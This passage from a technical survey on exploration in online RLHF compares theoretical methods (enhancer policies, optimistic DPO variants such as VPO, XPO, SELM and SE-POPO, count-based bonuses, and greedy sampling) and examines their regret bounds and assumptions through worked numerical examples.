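The proof uses linearity in three places. First, linearity splits the error on a new comparison into the error in the reward weights and the width of the new feature difference, and the algorithm can calculate that width. Second, it lets labels on some answers reduce the uncertainty about other answers with similar features. Third, it limits the number of surprises to about $d$, because a linear reward has only $d$ unknown weights.

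The bound therefore depends on the number of reward features, not on the number of possible answers or the size of the language model. This is encouraging for a simple reward such as politeness, an example Xiong and colleagues give, but less so for general helpfulness, where nobody knows the features in advance and $d$ may be very large. Xiong and colleagues note that the argument extends to other classes of reward function if the number of surprises is still limited.

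### When the reference policy can be the enhancer

If the old labels already cover the best policy, no search for uncertainty is necessary. The proof splits the main agent's shortfall into two errors, each measured against the reference policy. The new pairs compare the main agent with the reference policy, so they reduce the error in the main agent's lead. The old labels must reduce the error in the best policy's lead. When there are about as many old pairs as new ones, the number of new labels needed is roughly

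$$\frac{d^2 + d\,C^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ is larger when the old labels cover the best policy less well. If $C$ is no larger than $\sqrt{d}$, this is no worse than explicit exploration, apart from constants. Llama 2, which used nearly as many new comparisons as old ones, fits the assumption about size, though that says nothing about $C$.

New labels may also improve the coverage. As the main agent approaches the best policy, comparing it with the reference policy comes closer to measuring the difference between the best policy and the reference policy. Xiong and colleagues expect a large gain from this but leave it out of their formal bound. The gain depends on the main agent first moving in the right direction. When the reference policy writes C 1% of the time, using it as the enhancer produces only 17 useful pairs in 1,000.

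Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, doubt that old data can cover the best policy for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between Google's Gemma-7B-it, which could supply the old data, and Gemma-2B-it, the model to be trained. This shows that the two models write very different text, but it is weaker evidence about coverage, which in the linear theory depends only on the features that affect reward.

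### Combining old labels with new exploration

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, object to the assumption that the old data cover the best policy. In each round, their algorithm trains an optimistic version of DPO on all the new labels and a random sample of old ones. The old labels reduce how much exploration is still needed, even if they come from poor policies that never produce the best answers.

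For linear rewards, they state that the error after $T$ new labels is about $\sqrt{d\,d_{\text{hyb}}/T}$, leaving out a factor that grows exponentially with the largest reward. $d$ is the number of features, and $d_{\text{hyb}}$ is the number of feature directions that the old labels barely cover. They also prove that any method using only old labels, or only new ones, has an error of at least about $\sqrt{d^2/T}$ on some problem, where $T$ is the number of labels it uses. With 100 features and 10 directions that the old labels barely cover, these formulas imply that the hybrid method would need a tenth as many new labels as a method using only new ones to reach the same error.

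This improvement is doubtful as stated. A learner with no old data could spend half its budget on a well-spread set of pairs, treat them as old data, and run the hybrid method with the other half. On problems where spreading the pairs is easy, $d_{\text{hyb}}$ would be close to zero, and the learner would beat a lower bound that applies to every online method. The proof seems to go wrong where it drops the well-covered directions from a sum to which they still contribute. Bose and colleagues' more general theorem avoids this problem by bounding the error by a measure of the remaining exploration, which old labels can only reduce, multiplied by a factor that grows with the share of old labels in the mixture.

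Their experiment used a simulated problem with 500 possible answers and 100 reward features. Starting from 500 old pairs written by the reference policy, the hybrid method had a smaller shortfall than purely online or offline methods with the same total number of labels. This supports mixing old and new labels in a small linear problem, but they did not test a language model.

### Preferences without a reward function

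Ye and colleagues use the general preference model, in which $P(x,a^1,a^2)$ is the probability that a labeller prefers $a^1$ to $a^2$. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. Then no single answer is best. For example, a policy that always writes A loses 73% of its comparisons with one that always writes C. A policy that writes each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival.

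Ye and colleagues therefore define the best policy as the Nash equilibrium of a game. Each player's payoff is its win rate minus its KL penalty plus its opponent's KL penalty. At the equilibrium, no rival can beat the policy after accounting for both penalties. The main agent plays the equilibrium for the estimated $P$, and the enhancer again maximises uncertainty relative to the main agent.

Since there are no reward features, they measure uncertainty by comparing candidate preference functions with the estimate. For a proposed pair of policies, they take the candidate's disagreement with the estimate about the win rate and divide it by the square root of

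$$\lambda + \text{the sum of squared disagreements on past pairs}.$$

The uncertainty is the largest such ratio over all candidates. Suppose a candidate disagrees with the estimate by 0.3 on the new comparison and by 0.01 on each of 100 past ones. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the ratio is about 2.1, because the past labels hardly distinguish the candidate from the estimate. If the two disagreed by 0.1 on each past comparison, the ratio would be about 0.3.

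The *eluder coefficient* adds up the squares of these ratios over the rounds, capping each at 1, for the worst possible sequence of policies. It replaces the number of features in the proof. The algorithm needs about twice as many rounds as the eluder coefficient, and the total number of labels grows with the square of that coefficient, the logarithm of the number of candidate functions, and $1/\varepsilon^2$. As in the linear case, the theorem assumes nothing about old data. It does assume that the true preference function is among the candidates and that the equilibrium can be computed exactly.

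Part of the motivation is empirical. Ye and colleagues trained a conventional reward model and a model that reads both answers together, using the same data and the same 8-billion-parameter base model. The paired model identified the better answer in 94.8% of reasoning comparisons, compared with 87.8% for the reward model. In the other three categories, the two models were within two percentage points. Reading two answers side by side may make errors easier to spot, so the gain doesn't show that people's preferences contain cycles.

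### A pessimistic main policy with an exploring partner

In Xiong et al. and Ye et al., the main agent is greedy. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, combines an enhancer with a pessimistic main policy. Each round starts from the previous round's main policy and has two phases:

1. Find the enhancer with the greatest uncertainty relative to the previous main policy, with no KL limit. Label one pair, with one answer from each policy.
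2. Collect all reward functions that explain the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Choose the new main policy whose improvement over the previous one is largest under the least favourable of these rewards.

The second phase uses the cautious method for fixed data, with the previous main policy as the baseline, so with high probability the new policy is no worse than the previous one.

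The enhancer generates one answer in every pair, so the comparisons stay informative even though the main policy is cautious. By the guarantee for fixed data, the main policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the best policy's width relative to the baseline. No policy has a larger such width than the enhancer, so the bound on the shortfall shrinks as the enhancer's width does.

Jia proves that regret grows at most like $\kappa d\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ rounds, where $\kappa$ corresponds to the $1/\gamma$ in the earlier bounds, and that no algorithm can do better than $d\sqrt{K}$ on every problem. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\kappa^2 d^2/\varepsilon^2$ labels, the same rate as for the greedy main agent. But the two errors are measured under different objectives, because Jia's has no KL penalty.

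Jia also analyses rewards that add up over the words of an answer, with separate weights for each position. For answers of length $H$, this multiplies the bound on the number of labels by $H^3$.

### What replaces the enhancer in practice

An exact enhancer requires the uncertainty width, which has no formula for a neural network. Xiong and colleagues suggest looking instead for a policy that differs from the main agent while staying fairly close to it in KL divergence, and they describe three methods in use:

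- **Snapshots.** Anthropic, in training its Claude models, compared answers from versions of the model saved at different points in training.
- **Temperature.** Meta's Llama 2 project also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.
- **Best-of-n.** The main agent writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score.

Best-of-n comes with a limit on how far it moves. Let $u$ be the share of the main agent's answers that score below a given answer. If no two answers tie, picking the best of $n$ multiplies that answer's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that best-of-n picks gives

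$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{best-of-}n\,\|\,\pi_t) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

and ties only lower it. For $n = 8$ the bound is about 1.20, and for $n = 4$ it is about 0.64. With $\tau = 0.1$, best-of-8 therefore satisfies the KL limit whenever its width relative to the main agent is at least 0.12.

But a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee an informative comparison. In the three-answer example, B has the highest estimated reward and C has the most uncertain estimate. The main agent writes one answer in each pair, and the table shows how many pairs compare C with another answer under each substitute.

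| Who writes the other answer | Useful pairs in 1,000 if the reference writes C a third of the time | Useful pairs in 1,000 if the reference writes C 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The main agent | 384 | 14 |
| The reference policy | 420 | 17 |
| The main agent at temperature 2 | 419 | 72 |
| Best-of-8, ranked by estimated reward | 260 | 7 |
| The exact enhancer | 740 | 993 |

Best-of-8 is worse than sampling both answers from the main agent, since it nearly always picks B. It favours answers with high estimated rewards, whether or not those estimates are uncertain. It can still help by producing pairs that differ more in estimated reward, which give information about features the reward model already scores highly.

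A higher temperature makes every unlikely answer more common, including answers the labels have already shown to be poor. The table treats temperature as acting on whole answers, but in practice it acts on each word choice, so much of the added variety may be in wording. Snapshots differ by the training between them, which follows the reward estimate, so a feature the estimate ignores may stay rare in both snapshots.

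Who ranks the answers also matters. Ye and colleagues use a tournament to pick the best of four answers, and their description suggests that the true preference function ranks them. If so, the method could find C whenever the main agent happens to write it, even if the estimate undervalues C. But a tournament among four answers takes three comparisons per prompt, which the labelling budget should include.

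None of the three substitutes uses an uncertainty estimate. Xiong and colleagues used the reference policy or best-of-8 as the enhancer in their experiments, so the improvements they report over successive rounds are not evidence for the exploration their theorem describes.

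## Optimistic training objectives, and proofs that some still choose poor comparisons

Optimistic training objectives explore without an exact enhancer or a separate measure of uncertainty. They change the loss so that the fitted policy favours answers whose rewards remain uncertain given the labels.

### The shared objective

Let $\ell(r)$ be the log-likelihood of all labels so far under a reward function $r$, and let $V(r)$ be the best value of the KL-regularised objective $J$ that any policy could reach if $r$ were true. The optimistic fit is

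$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r\,\big[\,\ell(r) + \alpha\,V(r)\,\big],$$

and the next policy is the best one for $r_{t+1}$. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the greedy policy. A positive $\alpha$ selects, among reward functions that explain the labels about equally well, one that promises a high value. New labels can expose a false promise, provided that the comparisons test it.

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen and colleagues identify this form as the common core of three 2024 methods: value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), exploratory preference optimization (XPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM).

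For a single prompt, $V(r)$ equals $\tau\log Z$, where $Z$ is the normalising constant of the best policy. Adding 1 to every answer's reward raises this by 1 and leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the fit could inflate its promise without saying anything about which answer is better. The usual repair subtracts the average reward of a *calibration policy* $\pi_{\text{cal}}$, which serves as a baseline:

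$$V(r) = \tau\log Z - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}[r(a)].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to one answer's reward to zero shows what the bonus does:

$$\text{predicted wins of } a - \text{actual wins of } a = \alpha\,\big(\pi_r(a) - \pi_{\text{cal}}(a)\big).$$

The predicted wins are the sum of the Bradley–Terry win probabilities over all labelled pairs that include $a$. An ordinary maximum-likelihood fit makes the predicted wins equal the actual wins. The optimistic fit overrates answers that its policy generates more often than the calibration policy does and underrates the others.

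Suppose the fitted policy writes an answer 40% of the time, the calibration policy writes it 10% of the time, and $\alpha = 5$. The reward is then fitted as if the answer had won 1.5 more of its comparisons than it did. This raises its reward by about 0.6 if people compared it ten times with answers of similar quality, and by about 0.006 if they compared it a thousand times. The bonus therefore shrinks as labels accumulate, without anyone having to compute a confidence width.

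The same equation also implies that an answer the current policy rarely writes gets no increase in its estimated reward, however uncertain that reward is. The likelihood is concave in the rewards but $V$ is convex, so their sum can have several peaks. Training by small steps may settle on one that does not favour the uncertain answer, whereas the proofs assume that the optimisation finds the highest peak.

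### The losses of VPO, SELM and XPO

Developers can drop the reward model in the same way as in DPO. Writing the reward as $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus $\tau\log Z$ turns the calibrated value into

$$V = -\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right].$$

The bonus now penalizes the probability that the policy gives to the calibration policy's answers. If the calibration policy is the reference policy, $V$ equals $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, so the optimistic term rewards the policy for moving away from the reference.

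Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, propose XPO as a one-line change to DPO. After $t$ rounds, training minimises

$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\pi(\tilde a_i) \;-\; \sum_{\text{labelled pairs}}\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(a^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(a^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^-)}\right),$$

where $a^+$ is the winner of a pair, $a^-$ is the loser and $\tilde a_i$ is the answer that the reference policy wrote in round $i$. The second sum is the DPO loss. The first sum lowers the probability of the reference policy's answers, and the DPO loss resists wherever people preferred those answers.

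The methods differ in the calibration policy and in who writes the answers that people compare:

| Method | Term added to the DPO loss | Who writes the pair |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ on the calibration policy's answers | The current policy writes both |
| SELM | $\log\pi$ on the reference policy's answers | The current policy and the reference policy |
| XPO | $\log\pi$ on the reference policy's answers from past pairs | The current policy and the reference policy |

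This description of SELM's sampling rule follows Li and Yan's *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, which treats the rule as the same as XPO's. VPO's implementation uses the losing answers from the labelled pairs in place of the calibration policy's answers. VPO's derivation assumes that the calibration policy's answers have an average reward of zero, which may not hold for the losing answers.

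Xie and colleagues give the fullest guarantee of the three. It does not require the reference policy to cover good answers. It depends instead on *coverability*, which asks how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover every policy under consideration. With two possible answers, a distribution that writes each of them half the time gives every answer at least half the probability that any policy gives it, so the coverability coefficient is at most 2, even if the reference policy almost never writes the better answer. After $T$ rounds, the best of the policies falls short by about

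$$(V_{\max}+R)\,e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\log|\Pi|}{T}},$$

leaving out logarithms of $T$. Here $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverability coefficient, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, $R$ is the largest possible reward and $V_{\max}$ limits how far a candidate may depart from the reference policy. The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7.4 when $R = 1$ and about 22,000 when $R = 5$. The number of labels grows with its square.

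They also prove that passive exploration, where the greedy policy writes both answers in every pair, can fail in a problem with two answers. For some reference policy, with constant probability, the policy in each of the first $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\tau)}$ rounds falls short of the best by at least 1/8. That is about 134,000 rounds with $\tau = 0.01$ but only 6 with $\tau = 0.05$, so the result matters mainly when the KL penalty is very weak.

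### What the proof about failed bonuses establishes

Li and colleagues, a different group from Li and Yan, argue that existing bonuses are not optimistic. They call a bonus optimistic if it pushes less strongly towards an answer the more often earlier policies generated it, a definition that does not mention uncertainty widths. In their proofs, the reference policy takes the place of all earlier policies.

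They then examine the objective without the calibration term, where $V = \tau\log Z$. Any reward function splits into $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which the labels constrain, and $\tau\log Z$, which they don't constrain because it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The uncalibrated bonus depends only on the second term, so fitting with or without the bonus gives the same set of policies.

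The abstract makes the stronger claim that existing bonuses under KL regularisation push exploration towards answers the reference policy already prefers. For the ordinary KL penalty, the paper proves only that the uncalibrated bonus has no effect. Its proof that the bonus drives the policy back to the reference requires $x f''(x)$ to rise or fall with $x$, where $f$ is the function that defines the penalty. For ordinary KL, $f(x) = x\log x$ and $x f''(x)$ is always 1, so every policy maximises the bonus equally well.

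The claim does hold for two other penalties. *Forward KL* swaps the two policies in the divergence, and the Hellinger distance compares the square roots of their probabilities. For all three penalties, the bonus is an average over the reference policy's answers of a simple function of $u$, where the existing formula has $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

| Penalty | Bonus, leaving out constants | With $u = \pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | With the corrected choice $u = 1/\pi$ |
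|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL | Average of $u$ | Always 1 | Average of $1/\pi$ |
| Hellinger | Average of $\sqrt{u}$ | Highest when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Average of $1/\sqrt{\pi}$ |
| Forward KL | Average of $\log u$ | Highest when $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Average of $-\log\pi$ |

The corrected version, the *general exploratory bonus*, keeps the formula and replaces $u$ with a quantity that falls as $\pi$ rises. Besides $1/\pi$, Li and colleagues try a constant minus $\pi$, and an inverse hyperbolic tangent of $1-\pi$ plus a constant. Each one lowers the probability of the reference policy's answers, especially those that policy writes often. In practice, the researchers apply the bonus only to losing answers, so that it doesn't lower the probability of answers people preferred. The three versions differ greatly in scale, and their weights in one experiment were 50, 0.05 and 0.000005.

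Under ordinary KL, the correction changes less than the paper's title might suggest, because choosing $u = 1-\log\pi$ gives the average of $-\log\pi$, the bonus that SELM and XPO already train on. Li and colleagues count those methods as special cases of their own. SELM avoids the cancellation because it subtracts the reference policy's average reward, which is the calibration described above. The proof therefore applies to a formula that these methods do not train on. Li and colleagues' own baseline did train on it, and under ordinary KL it scored the same as plain DPO. The proof also assumes that the constant $\tau\log Z$ can vary freely, which it can't if developers cap the rewards.

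The definition of optimism is also incomplete, because an answer that the reference policy seldom writes need not have an uncertain reward. It may share all its relevant features with answers that people have compared thousands of times, or later policies may have written it often. A bonus that depends only on the reference policy's probabilities keeps pushing the policy away from the answers that the reference policy favors, even after the labels have made the rewards clear.

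### An optimistic policy that compares two bad answers

Li and Yan accept the calibrated objective and study which pairs people end up comparing. Xie and colleagues had already warned that drawing both answers from the current policy can stop exploration, even when the reference policy has good coverage. Li and Yan prove that this can happen with VPO.

Their example has three answers and no prompt. The true reward is 1 for $a_0$ and 0 for both $a_1$ and $a_2$. The reference policy generates each answer with probability $1/3$. The calibration policy generates $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $p < 1/4$ each, and otherwise generates $a_0$. The algorithm assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and some limit $R$. In each round, the current policy generates both answers in a single pair.

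With probability 4/9, the first pair doesn't contain $a_0$. The label then depends only on the gap between $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the optimistic fit can set the gap between them and $a_0$ freely. Because the calibration policy mostly writes $a_0$, giving $a_0$ a low reward and the others high rewards increases the optimistic objective. For example, suppose $R = 1$, $\tau = 0.1$ and the calibration policy always writes $a_0$. A reward of 0 for $a_0$ and 1 for the others then yields a promised value of 0.96, while the true rewards yield −0.11.

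The next policy therefore writes $a_0$ at most once in about 22,000 answers. It writes $a_1$ and $a_2$ instead, so people compare those two, and their votes add evidence that the two are equally good. The policy favours $a_1$ and $a_2$ because their quality relative to $a_0$ is uncertain, and comparing them with each other can't reduce that uncertainty.

Li and Yan show that, when $R/\tau$ is at least 3, the shortfall has at least a 16% chance of staying above 1/2 in every round from the second until round $\tfrac12 e^{R/\tau}$, which is about round 11,000 in the case above. The actual shortfall in that case is at least 0.93 per round, so the regret over that period would exceed 10,000, compared with roughly 100 under a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$.

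The length of the trap depends on the reward limit divided by the KL weight. If $R/\tau$ is exactly 3, the theorem covers only ten rounds. The trap also depends on collecting one pair at a time. If people labelled ten pairs in the first round, the chance that none contained $a_0$ would be 0.03%. Developers who collect thousands of labels per round would not fall into this trap, but for real prompts there may be good answers that the reference policy would not write even in thousands of attempts. Those answers would stay out of the comparisons for much longer than $a_0$.

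### A weak reference policy that loses every comparison

The obvious fix is to have the calibration policy write one of the two answers, so that the comparison tests the gap that the bonus exploits. XPO does this, using the reference policy as the calibration policy. This would work well in the example above, because the reference policy writes $a_0$ a third of the time.

It works badly if the reference policy's usual answer is poor. In Li and Yan's other example, $a_0$ has reward 0, $a_1$ has reward $R$ and $a_2$ has reward $R-2$. The reference policy produces $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probability $1/\kappa$ each, and $a_0$ otherwise. A larger $\kappa$ therefore means a reference policy that matches people's preferences less closely.

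With $R = 10$, $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\tau = 0.1$, both good answers almost always beat $a_0$. Answer $a_1$ loses to it about once in 22,000 comparisons, and $a_2$ about once in 3,000. Until one of them loses, the labels are equally consistent with any high reward for either, and the optimistic fit gives both the maximum. The policy then writes each half the time, although people would prefer $a_1$ to $a_2$ in 88% of direct comparisons. The resulting regret is about 0.93 per round.

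Those direct comparisons almost never happen, because the reference policy produces $a_1$ or $a_2$ only about twice in 10,000 rounds. Comparing $a_2$ with $a_0$ gives about 1/750 as much information about the reward gap as comparing two responses with equal reward, and comparing $a_1$ with $a_0$ gives about 1/5,500 as much.

Li and Yan prove that, for $\tau \le 1$ and $\kappa \le e^{R/\tau}$, with probability at least 1/64 the shortfall is at least 0.01 in every round after the first until round $\kappa$ or $\tfrac12 e^{R}$, whichever comes sooner. These constants are small because the proof counts only runs in which the reference policy writes nothing but $a_0$ and never wins. In the case above, that happens about 2% of the time. In a typical run, the reference policy would win a couple of comparisons in 10,000 rounds, and the algorithm would learn slowly from them.

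This failure requires large reward gaps. The example needs $R$ to be at least 2, and at $R = 2$ the term $\tfrac12 e^R$ is less than 4 rounds. With rewards between 0 and 1, even the worst answer wins often enough for comparisons with it to be informative. Prompts with one correct solution and many wrong ones come closer to Li and Yan's case.

### Comparing successive policies

Li and Yan replace the fixed calibration policy with the current one. In round $t$, their algorithm does the following:

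1. The previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ and the current policy $\pi_t$ each write one answer, and people compare the two.
2. The optimistic fit uses $\pi_t$ as its calibration policy, so the bonus favours answers whose reward is uncertain relative to what $\pi_t$ writes.
3. The best policy for the new reward estimate becomes $\pi_{t+1}$, and in the next round its answer meets one from $\pi_t$.

The bonus and the comparison now concern the same gap. Suppose that, in the example with two bad answers, the policy has come to write only $a_1$ and $a_2$. Relative to that policy, $a_0$ is the uncertain answer, so the next fit raises it. People then compare $a_0$ with $a_1$ or $a_2$, and $a_0$ wins 73% of the time. In the example with a weak reference policy, successive policies soon stop writing $a_0$, and people compare $a_1$ with $a_2$.

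The regret bound needs an assumption about how far the reference policy disagrees with people. Whenever the odds that people prefer one answer to another are at least $m$ to 1, the reference policy must write the better answer at least $1/\kappa$ times as often as the worse one. Regret after $T$ rounds is then at most

$$\big(m + \kappa^{\tau}\,T^{(\tau+1)/(\tau+2)}\big) \times \text{a polynomial in the number of answers, } R \text{ and } \log T.$$

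The bound has no factors exponential in $R$ or $1/\tau$, unlike the earlier bounds for VPO, XPO and SELM, but it grows faster with $T$. The exponent on $T$ is 0.524 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.667 for $\tau = 1$, compared with 0.5 in the earlier bounds. After 10,000 rounds, this makes the $T$ term about 125 or 460 instead of 100. Li and Yan conjecture, but don't prove, that some increase in the exponent is unavoidable without the exponential factors. A badly matched reference policy has little effect on the bound when the KL penalty is weak, since $10{,}000^{0.1}$ is about 2.5.

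The theorem covers only a bandit without prompts, in which the same few answers are available in every round. The bound includes a term that grows with the square of the number of answers. Since regret can't exceed roughly $R$ per round, the bound is informative over 10,000 rounds only if there are fewer than about ten answers, even before counting constants and logarithms. The bandit also has no features that would let a label on one answer inform the estimate for another. Comparing successive policies could carry over to language models, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them, and Li and Yan leave the extension to prompts for future work.

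### SE-POPO: a bonus on win rates

The example with a weak reference policy shows why exponential factors arise. For a given rival answer,

$$\text{error in reward} \approx \frac{\text{error in win rate}}{\sigma'(\text{reward gap})}.$$

Labels measure win rates directly, and when the reward gap is large, the slope $\sigma'$ is so small that an error of about one percentage point in the win rate can mean an error of 1 in the reward. Xie and colleagues considered the resulting exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

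Chen and colleagues remove it with an algorithm called SE-POPO, short for self-exploring preference-incentive online preference optimization. It replaces the bonus on value with a bonus on predicted win rate:

$$r_{t+1} = \arg\max_r\big[\ell(r) + \alpha\,G(r)\big], \qquad G(r) = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(r(a) - r(a')\big)\big],$$

where $a$ comes from the best policy for $r$ and $a'$ comes from a *sampler*, a policy that stays fixed for a long stretch of rounds and writes one answer in every pair. The bonus does not reward the fit for raising an answer from 4 to 5 if the sampler's answers are worth 0, since the win rate hardly changes.

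With the sampler fixed, the bound on preference regret, the shortfall in win rates defined in the first section, grows roughly like $\sqrt{dT}$ for $d$ features, plus a term for the KL penalty, and has no exponential factor. Converting it into a bound on reward doesn't add one if the sampler is good. When the reward of the policy's answer is at most 1 higher than that of the sampler's, the shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times the shortfall in win rate.

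The reference policy is seldom that good, so SE-POPO improves the sampler over about $R$ stages, using the policy from each stage as the sampler for the next. Suppose the best answer beats the current sampler's answer 99% of the time and a stage leaves a shortfall of 10 percentage points. The new policy's answer then wins 89% of the time, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 2.1 over the current sampler. A sampler far behind the best answer therefore gains at least a fixed amount of reward in every stage, until it is close enough for the conversion to lose little.

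The number of labels needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows like $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithms and the dependence on the number of candidate reward functions. For $R = 5$, $R^7$ is about 78,000, whereas the square of XPO's factor $e^{2R}$ is about 485 million.

The main theorem assumes that the win probability is a linear function of known features of the pair. A linear reward passed through the Bradley–Terry curve does not generally have this form, so a problem with few reward features might need many preference features. Chen and colleagues state that the argument extends to broader classes. The theorem also requires $\tau$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.01 at 10,000 labels. The guarantee therefore applies to reward without the KL penalty and does not cover the fixed $\tau$ under which Li and Yan prove their regret bound.

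Optimising the full bonus means generating new answers throughout training, which Chen and colleagues found too slow. They drop the policy's own answer from the bonus and maximise

$$\text{DPO log-likelihood} + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\text{sampler}}\left[\sigma\!\left(-\tau\log\frac{\pi(a')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')}\right)\right].$$

The difference from the full bonus is at most $\tau/2$ times the KL divergence of the unpenalised best policy from the reference, so it matters little when $\tau$ is small. This practical version is much like XPO, since both lower the probability of the other writer's answers. XPO's term pushes that probability down equally hard however unlikely the answers become, whereas SE-POPO's term flattens out. Once $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ reaches −5, its slope is about a fortieth of its slope at zero. Chen and colleagues note that both terms also encourage longer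 answers, which is a side effect rather than exploration.

### Bonuses computed from past comparisons

The DPO versions of these bonuses depend on the policy's probabilities and don't track what people have compared. Count-based online preference optimization (COPO) adds to the DPO objective a bonus that shrinks the more often an answer has appeared in the data. This follows from the linear theory. If every answer had its own feature, the width of an answer that had appeared $N$ times would be about $c/\sqrt{N}$.

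Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so an exact count would be 0 or 1 for nearly all of them. COPO estimates a *pseudo-count* with a coin-flip counter:

1. Attach a list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1, to every prompt and answer in the data.
2. Train a small network to predict the flips from a representation of the prompt and answer.
3. Take the root mean square of the network's outputs as an estimate of $1/\sqrt{N}$.

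The network can't predict a random flip, so its best output is the average. If an answer appears once, the average is +1 or −1, which has size 1. If it appears 100 times with a new flip each time, the average typically has a size of about 0.1. Similar answers have similar representations, so the network averages over their flips too, and an answer that resembles many others receives a small bonus even if nobody has judged it. For an answer unlike anything in the data, the estimate depends on how the network extrapolates.

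A count would help in Li and Yan's example with two bad answers. After 100 comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$, both would have a bonus of 0.1, and $a_0$ would have the largest possible bonus. But the count doesn't depend on what an answer is compared with. If one policy then generated 100 pairs with $a_0$ on both sides, the count for $a_0$ would reach 200 and its bonus would fall to 0.07, although nobody had compared it with any other answer.

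Data-dependent exploration (DEPO), which Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, computes its bonus from past comparisons. The uncertainty width that the first section took from their proof avoids this flaw because it uses the difference between the two answers in each pair. In the same example, with a separate feature for each answer and $\lambda = 1$, 100 comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ reduce the width of the gap between them from $1.41c$ to $0.10c$, but reduce the width of the gap between $a_0$ and $a_1$ only to $1.23c$. Another 100 comparisons of $a_0$ with itself would not reduce it further, because the difference within each pair is zero. For a language model, the width depends on the features that represent the answers, and it would be zero for two answers that differ only in ways the features omit.

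## Proofs that greedy sampling is enough, and what they assume

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that a learner needs neither an exploration bonus nor an enhancer, provided it keeps the KL penalty. Their regret bound grows like $\log T$, more slowly than the $\sqrt{T}$ bound of Xiong and colleagues. It also contains a factor that grows exponentially as the KL weight falls, so whether the theorem is informative for a language model depends on the size of that factor.

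### One greedy answer and one from the reference policy

The algorithm starts with the reference policy as its greedy policy and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt. The greedy policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other.
2. A labeller picks the better answer.
3. Fit the reward estimate to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Take the best policy for that estimate as the next greedy policy, still measuring the KL penalty from the original reference policy.

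Xiong and colleagues use the same pairing when old labels already cover the best policy. Wu and colleagues need no old labels. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the true reward function is one of $N$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the greedy policy's regret after $T$ rounds is then at most of order

$$e^{1/\tau}\; d\; \log(NT/\delta),$$

where $d$ is the eluder coefficient, which limits how often a new pair can surprise the learner. They prove a bound of the same form for general preferences, where Ye and colleagues' result implies only $\sqrt{T}$.

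### Why the regret grows only logarithmically

With the KL penalty, a small error in the reward estimate lowers the objective very little. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, their true rewards are equal, and $\tau = 0.1$. If the estimated reward gap is wrong by 0.1, the greedy policy produces one answer 73% of the time instead of 50%, and its objective is 0.011 below the optimum. If the estimate is wrong by 0.01, the shortfall is about 0.00012, roughly 90 times smaller. For small errors, the shortfall is roughly proportional to the square of the error, because the objective is flat around the best policy.

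Wu and colleagues turn this into a bound on the shortfall in each round:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error in the reward gap})^2\big].$$

The right side averages over pairs of answers, one from the reference policy and one from $\pi'$, the best policy for some reward function between the estimate and the truth. The error after $t$ rounds is of order $1/\sqrt{t}$, so its square is of order $1/t$, and the total over $T$ rounds grows like $\log T$. Xiong and colleagues bound the shortfall by the width itself rather than its square, which adds up to order $\sqrt{T}$.

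The classical proofs that no learner can guarantee regret below order $\sqrt{T}$ concern learners without a KL penalty, so they do not contradict this result. If two answers have rewards that differ by 0.01, a learner needs tens of thousands of labels to tell which is better. Without the penalty, it loses 0.01 each time it picks the worse one, or up to 100 over 10,000 rounds. With $\tau = 0.1$, the best policy writes the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so treating the two as equal adds about 1.2 to the regret over the same period.

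The square applies only once the error is smaller than about $\tau$. If people compare two answers of similar quality $n$ times, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $2/\sqrt{n}$, so reducing it to $\tau$ takes about $4/\tau^2$ comparisons. That is 4 for $\tau = 1$, 400 for $\tau = 0.1$ and 10,000 for $\tau = 0.02$.

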